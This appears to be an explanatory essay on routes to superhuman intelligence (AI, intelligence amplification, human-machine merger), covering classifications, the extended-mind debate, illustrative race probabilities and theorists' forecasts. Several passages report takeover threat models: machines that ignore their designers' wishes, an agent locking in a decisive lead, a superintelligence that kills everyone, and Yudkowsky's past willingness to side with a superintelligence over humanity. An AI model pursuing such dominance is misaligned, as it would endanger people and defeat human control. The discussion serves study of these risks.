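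All of this assumes that circuits can be conscious. If they can't, the patient's experience might fade over the hundred months while he kept insisting that he felt fine. Chalmers finds this implausible, because the patient would be sincerely and completely wrong about his own mind while reasoning normally. Sarosiek thinks awareness depends on a living body, and writes that "continuity of information is not continuity of being". Nobody has an experiment that would settle this, since the patient would give the same answers either way.

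Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care whether someone in the future has our memories, intentions and character, which is a matter of degree, rather than whether that person is us. On this view, a merged being that remembered your life and carried on your projects would give you much of what you want from survival, even if it wasn't strictly you. But the connection would weaken as the being grew. Vinge worried about this in 1993, asking what fellow-feeling a mind could have with its original self once it had become great enough.

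The identity objection doesn't make a merged superintelligence less possible, because the being would be equally intelligent whoever it was, but it could make volunteers harder to find. Vinge suspected that the idea of separate selves would stop being useful once minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might better indicate where one self ends and another begins. Ordinary conversation carries roughly 12 bits per second, counted the same way as for the speech implants, so by this measure today's patients are about as merged with their computers as with the people they talk to.

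## Where the three scenarios overlap and how to tell them apart

The division into AI, IA and HTM is one of several ways to sort the routes to superhuman intelligence. Other writers use between two and five categories, and often put the same technology in different ones. Vinge himself published three lists that all differ from one another.

### Other classifications

Vinge's NASA paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), names four routes by which science might produce superhuman minds. His *IEEE Spectrum* essay, *Signs of the singularity* (2008), names five. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also has five, which *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* diagrams, while Eden has only two. A dash in the table means that the route has no heading of its own.

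| Route | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 | Eden, 2016 | Threefold division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that thinks on its own | "Awake" computers | AI | Artificial intelligence | AI | AI |
| An emulated brain | – | – | Whole brain emulation | – | HTM or AI |
| A close link between person and computer | Intimate interfaces | IA | Brain-computer interfaces | IA | IA or HTM |
| Improved biology | Biology | Biomedical | Biological cognition | IA | IA |
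| People joined by networks | Networks and their users | Internet | Networks and organizations | – | IA |
| Chips embedded everywhere | – | Digital Gaia | – | – | AI |

In 1993 Vinge used "intelligence amplification" (IA) for both interfaces and networks, but by 2008 he used it only for interfaces. He never included biology, though in 2008 he said the biomedical route was much like IA, with computers involved only indirectly. Polygenic scores are a good example of this indirect role, since nobody could calculate them by hand. By the time of a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he no longer listed biology among the routes.

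In his Digital Gaia scenario, Vinge imagined that the small processors built into ordinary objects might form a network effective enough to count as a superhuman being, and that it would be nothing like a human mind. This scenario belongs under AI if the processors are only in objects, but his 2010 description also put them inside people, which would make it partly a merger.

Only the threefold division sorts close links between people and computers into different scenarios, depending on whether the person is still the one thinking. Its drawback is that it groups gene editing, chess programs and online collaboration together, though they have little in common except that people do the thinking. That drawback seems acceptable if you want to know whose minds would bring about the singularity. A government deciding which research to fund would find Bostrom's list more useful.

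Some writers sort scenarios by outcome instead of origin. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorts them by how many powerful machines there would be and whether one could dominate the rest. In one of the four outcomes, machines designed by humans never reach the human level, so any singularity would have to come through IA or HTM. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, uses the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve aftermaths, which include a libertarian utopia and a world where machines keep humans in a kind of zoo. Lists of outcomes can't replace a list of origins, because an emulated person could become a dictator as easily as a machine could.

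### Where the word "merger" comes from

AI and IA are established labels. HTM is much less so, and nobody has a clear claim to have introduced "human-technology merger" as the name of a separate scenario. To many AI researchers the same three letters mean "hierarchical temporal memory", a theory of the neocortex from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins. (Hawkins told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that runaway growth in machine intelligence would never happen.)

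The closest early wording to "human-technology merger" is in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The fifth, "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence", comes between the epoch of technology and one in which the universe "wakes up", so Kurzweil meant it as a stage of history rather than an alternative to AI.

Later writers treat merger as a category but don't agree on what goes in it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of long-term predictions, distinguishes the merger of human biology and machine intelligence from the intelligence explosion. Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* sorted answers from 32 researchers, most of them in AI, under six headings, including "human-machine merger." Helgi Páll Helgason's answer, under that heading, mentions direct integration with technology but expects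 fast interaction between enhanced humans and autonomous AIs, who would still think separately. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* titles its discussion of Kurzweil's forecast "The Merger" but describes a time when superintelligent machines replace humanity, which is nearly the opposite of a merger.

Other uses of "merger" are so broad that they imply it has already happened. *Instrumental succession* calls merger a present reality because people built language models from human thought. That explains where the models' abilities came from, but it doesn't merge the models with people, just as a child who learns everything she knows from her parents doesn't share a mind with them. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, a paper on human enhancement, counts an enhancing drug as merging with the body once the body metabolises it, a definition that arguably covers anyone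 who drinks coffee.

In *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*, the neurologist Philip Kennedy (2014) argued for a hybrid of brain and AI that would prevent the singularity from ever occurring. He took "singularity" to mean the point when AI overtakes humans, so people could prevent it by merging with AI and staying ahead of it. By Vinge's definition, which only requires minds greater than those of today's humans, their emergence could itself be the singularity.

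### Four questions

The labels are unreliable, so it is safer to ask about the minds themselves. The four questions below come with the answer one would expect in a clear case of each scenario.

| Question | AI | IA | HTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the thinking happen? | In the machine | In people, with help | In both together |
| Who sets the aims? | The machine, at least in practice | People | The combined mind |
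| What is lost if someone removes the machine? | All the superhuman thinking | Some ability, but not the thinker | Part of the mind |
| Does a particular person continue? | No, there was none to begin with | Yes | Supposedly |

A case counts as a singularity only if it also involves minds far more intelligent than today's humans, which none of these questions covers.

Engineers who work on human augmentation often rely on the question about aims. According to *A Motivational Model of BCI-Controlled Heuristic Search*, a defining feature of augmentation is that control stays strictly with the human. In one example, an analyst looks through satellite images as usual while electrodes on the scalp pick up signs that the brain has noticed something. Although this system is a brain-computer interface, it is still simply intelligence amplification (IA).

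Asking who sets the aims is much less useful for separating IA from HTM. In his 2010 talk, Vinge paraphrased the novelist David Brin's idea that computers might become a "neo-neocortex", supplying processing power while the organic part supplied desires and goals. The person sets the aims, as in IA, but an extra layer of cortex is also among the clearest examples of merger anyone has proposed.

Testing for merger by removing the machine and seeing what is lost has a different weakness. The test shows how much a mind depended on the machine, but a mind can depend on something that does no thinking, such as the heart. A large loss is evidence of merger only if the machine was also doing some of the thinking.

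### Five cases

The questions are more useful on cases where the label isn't obvious.

| Case | Where the thinking happens | Who sets the aims | What remains without the machine | Does a particular person continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist who relies all day on an AI assistant | Divided between them | The scientist | The scientist, working more slowly | Yes |
| A patient with an implant running a language model | Depends on what the model does | The patient, perhaps under the model's influence | A patient who can't speak, or one who can't reason as before | Yes |
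| An emulated brain run 1,000 times faster | In the machine | The emulation, or whoever owns the computer | Nothing | Disputed |
| Gene-edited researchers who build an AGI | In people, then in the AGI | People, then perhaps the AGI | The researchers | Yes |
| The internet and its users taken as one mind | In both | Nobody in particular | Billions of ordinary people | Yes, but none of them is the whole |

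The scientist looks like a simple case of IA, and the answers to most of the questions support this. It is harder to say where the thinking happens. If she asks the assistant for twenty candidate drugs and works out which to test, she is still doing much of the science. If she asks for a drug and gets one with a report she can't follow, the machine has done the science and the case belongs to the AI scenario, even though she set the aim. She might do both in one afternoon. If she were helpless without the assistant after twenty years, that would not make it a merger, because she might just have forgotten how to do the work, as drivers with satellite navigation forget how to read a map.

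The patient is less far-fetched than he may seem, because speech implants already use language models to turn uncertain guesses about sounds into likely words, though the model runs on a computer outside the head. Someone using one of these implants has the sentence in mind before the model does anything, so the system replaces their voice without changing their reasoning.

If the model moved into the implant and began to propose whole sentences, a patient who noticed a proposal and rejected it would be using a tool. It would be merger if the proposals felt like his own ideas and he built on them without knowing where they came from, because neither he nor anyone else could then say who had done the thinking. It would also be harder to say who sets the aims, because a model that finishes his sentences may change what he wants to say.

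The answers conflict most over emulation. All the thinking happens in a computer, which suggests the AI scenario, but if a particular person survives the procedure, the case belongs to HTM. Emerj calls emulations AIs and, in the next sentence, says they would essentially be real people. "Merger" is also not quite the right word, since there may be no biological part left to merge with.

Whether an emulation counts as an upload or an AI depends heavily on personal identity. An emulation made by averaging many donors' scans might think just as well as an upload of one person on the same computer, but it would be an AI because no particular person could have survived in it. Even a successful upload might not stay easy to classify for long. At a thousand times human speed, it would have eighty years of experience in 29 days, and might soon have very little in common with the person who was scanned.

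The gene-edited researchers are a hard case only because the story contains two kinds of mind. The questions give IA for the researchers and AI for their machine, so we need a rule for choosing between them. The definition of a singularity suggests asking about whichever mind first goes far beyond today's humans. If editing had given each researcher fifteen IQ points, they would still be within the present human range, and their work would be part of the history of an AI singularity. If they were already far outside that range, an IA singularity would have begun before they finished the machine. According to the *Visualization*, Bostrom allowed that enhanced biology might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself, or might mainly speed up work on AI and emulation.

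In 1993 Vinge counted a network of people as IA, and the internet's users do remain separate thinkers. But if the network is one mind, people and machines do its thinking together, and removing the machines would destroy it while leaving its users alive, which suggests merger. The question about aims has no good answer, because the users want different and often opposite things. The balance between people and machines may also shift. Vinge pointed out in 2010 that the human side has only a few billion people, however good the network, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If the machines came to do nearly all the thinking, the network would be an AI.

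The internet and its users are probably not one mind. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge's essay, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that a conscious being must be a single integrated system. A camera's million light sensors don't qualify, because each works independently. Koch and Tononi were writing about consciousness, which a superintelligence might lack, but integration also seems a fair requirement for calling many thinkers one mind. People in conversation are far more loosely connected than the two halves of a brain, so the internet's users seem more like the camera's sensors than like parts of a brain.

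Takahashi notes that the speed of light limits how quickly a spread-out mind can respond as a whole, and puts the human brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. Light could travel halfway round the world in 67 milliseconds, so a mind spread across the planet might respond as quickly as a person, but it could not act as a unit a thousand times faster.

Vinge thought that this scenario was the one most likely to leave people arguing about whether the singularity had happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network, and Norvig said that it hadn't. (It isn't obvious what Norvig would have had to see to say yes.)

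### The extended mind

All four questions assume that we can tell where a person's mind stops and a tool begins. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that the mind often stops somewhere outside the skull. (Clark and Chalmers explain in a note that their names appear in order of how strongly they believe this, so Chalmers was the more doubtful of the two.)

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit into gaps. A player can imagine the rotation, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn the shape on the screen, which takes about a third as long. They then imagine a future player whose implant does the rotation as fast as the computer. Most people would accept that the implant's work is part of this player's thinking. If so, it is hard to see why the computer's work isn't part of the thinking of the player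 who presses the button, since the main difference is where the rotation takes place.

The general rule behind this is the parity principle. Something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. A later version by Clark, which the philosopher Michael Wheeler quotes, makes clear that this is true only while the thing is doing that job.

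The paper's other example is about memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. They limit this claim to sources like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can consult easily and trusts automatically, and whose contents he accepted when he wrote them down.

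Accepting the thesis erases most of the line between IA and HTM, because a trusted tool is no longer separate from the person who uses it. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, people have been merging with technology since they learned to write, and only differences of degree remain, such as how fast and reliable the connection is. (It would also be very hard for anyone who predicts a merger to be wrong.)

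The scientist's AI assistant only partly fits the thesis. It is always available, and much of its work would count as thinking if it happened in her head. But Otto had already accepted everything in his notebook, whereas the assistant can give the scientist an answer she has never considered. In this respect it is more like a colleague, and we don't usually say that a colleague's reasoning is part of our own. Clark and Chalmers were willing to say so in some cases, and saw no reason in principle why one person's mind couldn't partly consist of another's. If they are right, the line between IA and AI also blurs, because a machine that thinks on its own could be part of its user's mind.

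Most critics reply that depending on a tool does not make it part of the mind. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa mocked the opposing view by asking why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. A pencil, like the mathematician's heart, may be necessary to a calculation without calculating anything. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, O'Regan describes the dispute as being about whether tools are part of thinking or only enable it.

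The critics are right that depending on a tool isn't enough to make it part of the mind, but they then have to say what would be enough. They often argue that the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed how to read them, while the states of his brain don't need a reader. O'Regan thinks that this can't settle the question, and that the debate has stagnated because neither side has a decisive argument left. The critics' argument is also harder to apply to language models than to notebooks, because a model's internal states affect what it does next whether or not anybody reads them.

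A critic can also apply the parity principle in reverse. If looking something up in a notebook on the desk isn't remembering, then looking it up in the same notebook inside Otto's head wouldn't be remembering either. The principle requires us to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't specify which one to start from.

Neither extreme leaves room for a separate HTM scenario. If every trusted tool is part of the mind, IA is already merger, and if nothing artificial can be part of a mind, even Kurzweil's extra neocortex is only a tool and gradual merger is a kind of IA. HTM is distinct only under a view between these two. One plausible view is that a machine becomes part of a person's mind when the person's unfinished thoughts and the machine's unfinished computations continually alter each other, so that neither could have reached the result alone. Otto's notebook fails this test because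 it does nothing until he writes in it or reads it. A scientist and an AI assistant that exchange a message every few minutes mostly fail it too, though they might pass if they exchanged a hundred a second. Where merger begins between those two rates is probably a matter of convention.

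## How the scenarios could compete, follow one another or coincide

Even where the three kinds of mind are easy to tell apart, they might not arrive separately. Efforts to create them might compete for the same researchers and money, one kind might make another possible, or two or all three might appear within a few years of each other. Some people want to choose the order because they think human survival depends on it.

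### A race between machines and people

Eden did not think AI and IA were mutually exclusive. He described a race between superintelligent machines and our superintelligent descendants, and thought its outcome might decide whether we saw the best or the worst development in human history.

The order in which the scenarios happen matters only if the first can affect the later ones. Superhuman machines could take the energy, chips and laboratories that enhanced people would need, or do so much science that nobody would keep paying for slow biological research. If enhanced people came first, they could decide whether anyone builds such machines, and on what terms.

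The philosopher David Pearce had asked whether our successors will also be our descendants. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) thought that improving embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce superintelligence. He put more hope in adults who edit their own genes. They would use software to simulate an edit, make it, become slightly cleverer and then design a better one. The software would only have to be good at biology, so progress in AI would help people keep up. Pearce therefore expected humans to enter a symbiosis with AI rather than lose to it.

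Pearce gives the example of mice with extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor, which learn better but also seem to feel more pain. He suggests that a person with the same edit could add another to dull the pain, but admits that the factors to consider would soon multiply.

The plan also works only if edits to an adult brain have a large effect. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would like that to be true but doubts it in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026), because the brain's developmental periods would already have passed. The software must also remain specialized throughout. Pearce had a reason to expect this, since he thought digital computers lacked consciousness and that full superintelligence needed it. But an intelligence explosion only requires machines that can design better machines, and an unconscious machine could do that.

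### How one route could lead to another

Enhanced people might build AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes AI research that scales up proven methods from speculative research on new ones. Money and computing power limit the first kind more, while the second is limited by a shortage of ideas that are very hard to come up with, so a generation with many more brilliant people would speed up the speculative research most.

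AI might also develop the technology for merger. It could speed up neuroscience and device design, then interpret the faint signals that the devices pick up. OpenAI, which has invested in the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs, expects AI to accelerate the company's research and help its interfaces work with limited and noisy signals (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). None of this requires AGI. If AGI does come first, the machines or their owners may decide whether merger is still worth pursuing.

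The last sequence runs from brain emulation to AGI. To emulate a brain, researchers have to find out which details of its wiring and chemistry matter. In the process they might discover how the brain learns, and engineers could build that into a machine without copying anyone's brain. This is easier than finishing the emulation, because the machine doesn't need a particular person's memories. A project to upload people could therefore produce an AI first. Bostrom gave this in *Superintelligence* as a reason to be careful about promoting emulation. The sequence is less important now that AI has come so far with little help from brain maps.

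### Several routes at once

Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of AI that the routes were "concurrent and interacting". He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers working on them, many of whom didn't know they were part of the enterprise. He considered this breadth one of the strongest arguments that a singularity was likely, since only one of the projects has to succeed.

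That argument is strongest if the routes can fail independently. Vinge noted in 1993 that three of his four routes depended largely on better computer hardware, so a long stall in hardware would have delayed all three.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge also asked what would happen if most or all of the routes succeeded. He had long compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, in which one new kind of mind left the others behind. He now thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer match. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared within some millions of years, and Vinge thought the coming era could see as much variety in decades. Enhanced people, merged minds and several kinds of machine might then all exist together, and no single one of them would be the singularity.

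Vinge thought the first of these minds to arrive might block the rest. He counted ordinary humans and our near-term enhancements as first-movers too, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. He also hoped that later minds would want to keep us. Machines may have weaknesses that living things don't, and after a disaster humans could serve as "the all-purpose backup". That would be a reason to keep some humans, though not necessarily all of them.

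### A race with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these relations affect one another. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of producing a singularity in any given year, IA 1% and HTM 0.5%. These rates are invented for illustration. Suppose too that the rates never change and that the routes don't affect each other. Each route's chance of coming first is then its own rate divided by the sum of the three:

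- AI: 5 / 6.5 = 77%
- IA: 1 / 6.5 = 15%
- HTM: 0.5 / 6.5 = 8%

The average wait for the first success is 1 / 0.065, or about 15 years. With AI alone it would be 20 years, so the two unlikely routes bring the expected date forward by nearly five years.

Partial success on one route could help another. The table compares the basic race with two versions that include this effect. In one, modestly enhanced researchers double the rate for AI. In the other, specialised AI speeds up progress towards IA and HTM fivefold.

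| Assumption | AI first | IA first | HTM first | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 77% | 15% | 8% | 15 years |
| Enhanced researchers help AI | 87% | 9% | 4% | 9 years |
| Specialised AI helps IA and HTM | 40% | 40% | 20% | 8 years |

Progress in AI could help enhance human intelligence, and enhanced people could help build AI. Both kinds of help would bring a singularity sooner, but they have opposite effects on whether people or machines are likely to reach superhuman intelligence first. Anyone who wants people to be first therefore needs to know which effect is larger, because enhancing people could speed up AI enough to reduce their chance.

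Complete success on one route can change how soon the others follow. If superhuman AI raised the rate for merger from 0.5% to 20% a year, the chance that merger follows within ten years would rise from 5% to 86%. Merger would still usually come later than AI, but only by a few years.

The route that comes first may not shape the outcome. Enhanced people might, for example, arrive first and spend twenty years designing machines that then do nearly all the thinking for the next thousand years. IA would have come first, and it would arguably also have shaped the outcome if the machines carried out their designers' wishes. If they didn't, AI would have shaped it.

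Takahashi gives a reason why a machine could matter more than enhanced or merged people even if it came second. In one of his scenarios, a single agent can effectively counter anything its opponents might do. He thinks enhanced or merged people would be less likely to reach that position because they start at the human level. Unless they rebuilt their own physical components, they would probably remain one group among many that depend on each other. A machine might have fewer such limits.

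An early lead can still be decisive. Takahashi points out that an agent might gain a temporary advantage by luck and make it permanent before the others catch up. In the basic race, AI arrives an average of 20 years after an IA singularity. That may be long enough for the enhanced people to write lasting rules or to prevent AI altogether.

### Enhancing people before building AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the race and then restart it in a different order. They set out the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

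1. Governments shut down the development of advanced AI.
2. Biologists find ways to raise human intelligence one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann.
3. A large number of these people spend years or decades on the alignment problem, that is, on how to make an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend.
4. Only then does anyone build a superintelligent machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely looks good. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. In most sciences, researchers can recover from this kind of mistake because their results expose it and they can try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there may be no second attempt with a superintelligence. Cleverer people might notice their own errors in advance, and unlike a machine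 they would start with roughly human motives.

The shutdown is essential to the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't be pursued alongside AI development, because even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment quickly during an arms race. They are much less sure about enhancement, want to explore other paths as well, and say that people who dislike the idea should still support the shutdown. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, their appeal to scientists and funders, adds that smarter people might negotiate better treaties, and that faster progress in medicine would weaken the case for rushing to build AI.

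Benson-Tilsen (2025) also favours enhancement, and in *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues for it with a reversal test. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one for avoiding it. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

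The first answer is too quick, since less intelligent people would presumably also take longer to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen collects every objection he can think of in the sequel, including a reason to doubt the second answer. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden rise in intelligence might leave them unable to regulate dangerous research. The present level of intelligence could then be safer than a slightly higher one, at least for a while.

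The most obvious objection, which a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* raises, is that a child enhanced today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years. At the invented rate of 5% a year, AI would have a 71% chance of arriving within 25 years. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, on the same forum, replies that nobody should be very confident that AGI is near, because machines still need far more examples than people do to learn something and are worse at coming up with good new concepts. That reply was stronger before AI began doing a substantial share of AI research. Still, a 29% chance of having enough time isn't negligible, and a halt would increase it.

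How much would a halt help? Suppose it cuts the rate for AI by nine-tenths for thirty years and then collapses. AI still comes first 53% of the time, IA 31% and HTM 16%. If people also use those years to raise the rate for IA permanently from 1% to 5%, IA comes first 77% of the time and AI only 15%. So a halt of that length does much more if the money and effort move to enhancement. (Yudkowsky and Soares could make do with less, because their plan calls for brilliant researchers and not for a full IA singularity.)

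A halt would also be hard to enforce. In 1993 Vinge argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets them first. Eden thought that a ban would drive research into unmonitored private laboratories, and that any controls would have to apply worldwide.

These objections are weaker for the largest projects, because inspectors can look for the many chips, heavy electricity use and heat of a big data centre. They are stronger for theoretical work, which a small group can do on ordinary computers and which enhanced people would speed up most. The longer the plan succeeds, the more people would be able to build a dangerous AI without a data centre, and the halt would have to restrain them too.

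### Would enhanced people make things safer?

Benson-Tilsen's sequel gives several other reasons why enhanced people might mostly speed up AI. Many researchers can work on AI capabilities at the same time, because there are plenty of experiments to run and one success suggests the next. Alignment research depends more on understanding earlier results in sequence, so extra people help less. Regulation depends on explaining the danger to politicians and giving them time to act, and a higher IQ does little to speed that up. AI companies might also rush to finish before enhanced rivals could replace them or persuade governments to stop them.

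He still supports enhancement and doesn't believe all of these objections, but some worry him. The jobs that very clever people choose now give reason for concern. One commenter points out that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. That may only show that most of them have other interests, but enhanced children would have other interests too, and AI companies would offer them well-paid jobs.

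Vinge was worried about the enhanced people themselves. An informal reviewer of his 1993 essay had remarked that IA for individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge took this seriously because, he said, millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one that began with "fang and talon". In 2010 he added that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because they expected to be the ones getting smarter. He thought extreme IA would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, but that it could also happen gradually.

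Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same human nature. They say humans come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest people share the basic social motives of the rest of us. Both claims could be true, because people are kind to some and ruthless to others. Power tends to bring out this difference, and a small group that controlled the only path to superintelligence would have a great deal of power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear, and they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people is mostly unworkable and ethically fraught, and prefers to make enhancement available to everyone.

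The amount of enhancement matters. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, the blogger beren (2025) considers a successor species with IQs that might reach 300 or more, and argues that getting such beings to share our values looks harder than getting AI to. Yudkowsky and Soares want people only a little beyond the best scientists, and we can learn much more about such people from our experience of brilliant people than we can about anyone with an IQ of 300. But nobody has explained how enhancement would stop there. The competitive pressure that Vinge thought would defeat a ban on AI also applies to enhancement, and a country that stopped at that level might not trust its rivals to do the same.

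### Merging to keep pace

If AI development cannot be halted, people could try to keep up with AI instead. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that governments would need unprecedented surveillance and coercion to limit AI. It expects that nobody will impose such limits for now, and hopes that people and machines will merge faster.

Elon Musk has been the best-known supporter of this idea since he launched Neuralink. The New Economy's *Merging humans with robots might be the only way to survive* described the company's aim as a mesh over the brain that would improve the wearer's thinking and give them high-speed computing. At a Neuralink event in 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough interface would let them choose to go along for the ride.

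Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He said merging was probably our best-case scenario. By June 2025 he sounded calmer, writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

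Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. The company raised $252 million in its first funding round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. When OpenAI announced its investment in January 2026, it gave a more modest reason than Altman had in 2017. It said that brain-computer interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and didn't mention human survival. An easier way to use a separate AI would be IA rather than merger, though Merge Labs' long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" goes further.

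Much less money is available for other kinds of enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement, which it described as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, compared merging with superhuman AI to hitching a lift from a speeding train. Benson-Tilsen, who helps to choose the projects, said it was unclear how brain interfaces could greatly raise intelligence, though he invited applicants to change his mind.

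The great practical advantage of merging over a halt is that it doesn't need a treaty. Companies can develop implants for patients, and earn money from them while improving them. But merging will let people keep pace with AI only if it arrives in time, and implants are improving far more slowly than AI. Altman and Musk, who recommend merging and are funding work on it, are also making it harder to keep pace, since Altman runs one of the leading AI companies and Musk founded another, xAI.

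Truthdig objects that a successful merger would itself mean the end of our species. Supporters could answer that choosing to become something else is different from dying out. That answer doesn't help anyone who refuses to merge and would then face both superhuman AI and superhuman people.

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese proposes to keep humans and machines roughly equal. Each time an AI improved itself, people would have to amplify human intelligence before it could do so again. This would solve the problem of timing if everyone complied. But it would be harder to enforce than a single halt, because every developer would have to stop after every round, perhaps for years if the amplification involved surgery or genetic changes, while any who cheated pulled further ahead.

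## Which scenario the theorists think most probable, and why

Of the nine well-known singularity theorists who have said fairly clearly which route they expect, five expect AI. Two of those five also promote human enhancement because they fear the outcome they expect.

### The 1998 debate

The theorists first disagreed about this openly in the debate that Robin Hanson organised about Vinge's essay. Most of the thirteen critics wrote about how fast the change would be, or whether we could understand what followed, and did not commit themselves to a route. (One of them, Mitchell Porter, later announced that he had discovered what would really happen, by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.)

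Benford thought most of humanity wouldn't take part in a singularity. Chislenko no longer expected a single event, and imagined a growing mixture of smarter people and smarter machines that most people would find equally confusing. The physicist Michael Nielsen assumed machines would surpass us within a few decades but doubted they would dominate us. He pointed out that humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things.

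Four of the thirteen theorists gave more definite answers. Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of humans and machines. He thought it could then spread quickly, and pictured billions of augmented humans working in companies whose software linked their minds. He also said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself.

Nick Bostrom expected people to build a superintelligent machine from scratch, perhaps within a few years of getting powerful enough hardware. He had more faith in neural networks and genetic algorithms than in classical AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning themselves. He thought that if the software turned out to be very hard to develop, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding human brains, running at high speed.

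Hanson also expected uploads, but not as a fallback. He thought that within a century some people would probably have uploaded, sped themselves up and started to modify their own minds, and that the easiest modifications would bring a spurt of economic growth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the singularity to come from a "seed AI", a program that could rewrite itself and might start far below human level. He thought the last stage of its self-improvement might take a fraction of a second. He told the mailing list that with a computer as powerful as a brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", though he called this a target, not a prediction.

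### How Vinge changed his mind

In 1993 Vinge had called IA a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI. By September 1998 he was no longer betting on it. After remarking that it was foolish to bet at all, he ranked the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. A very sudden take-off in a network of small, widely scattered processors, which he later called Digital Gaia.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage very complex software.
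3. IA, tied with "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually come to form one planetary organism.

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification might develop slowly at first and then explosively, and that it could surprise the public because the research behind it might not look relevant. Someone in the audience at a 1982 conference had told him that the Metaman scenario had already happened, centuries ago.

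In 2007 Vinge gave a talk at the Long Now Foundation about what might happen without a singularity, the scenario he had ranked second in 1998. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarises him as saying that AIs would drive it and would pass humans "with shocking suddenness" once they could educate themselves. The wording is Brand's and may be more dramatic than Vinge's.

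By 2010 Vinge was telling AI researchers that biological life "doesn't have legs" as a way to the singularity. He doesn't explain why in his notes, but he probably meant that brains, unlike computers, can't keep growing. He observed that enthusiasts had concentrated for twenty years on human-centred possibilities, such as IA and uploading, which were only part of what was coming. He still hoped that IA and networks of people would let something like humanity guide the rest.

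Most of Vinge's change of mind had therefore happened within five years of the 1993 essay. The change may also have been smaller than it looks, since people don't always take the easiest route first, and the 1993 essay had already listed computers that wake up first. Vinge died in March 2024. The leading AI systems of 2026 run in enormous data centres, nearly the opposite of the scattered processors he had expected.

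### Who else has moved

Yudkowsky still expects the AI scenario but has reversed his opinion of it. In 1998 he would have said without qualification that the singularity was a good thing. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. He warned readers that he would side with the singularity over humanity if it came to a choice. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want people to enhance human intelligence first.

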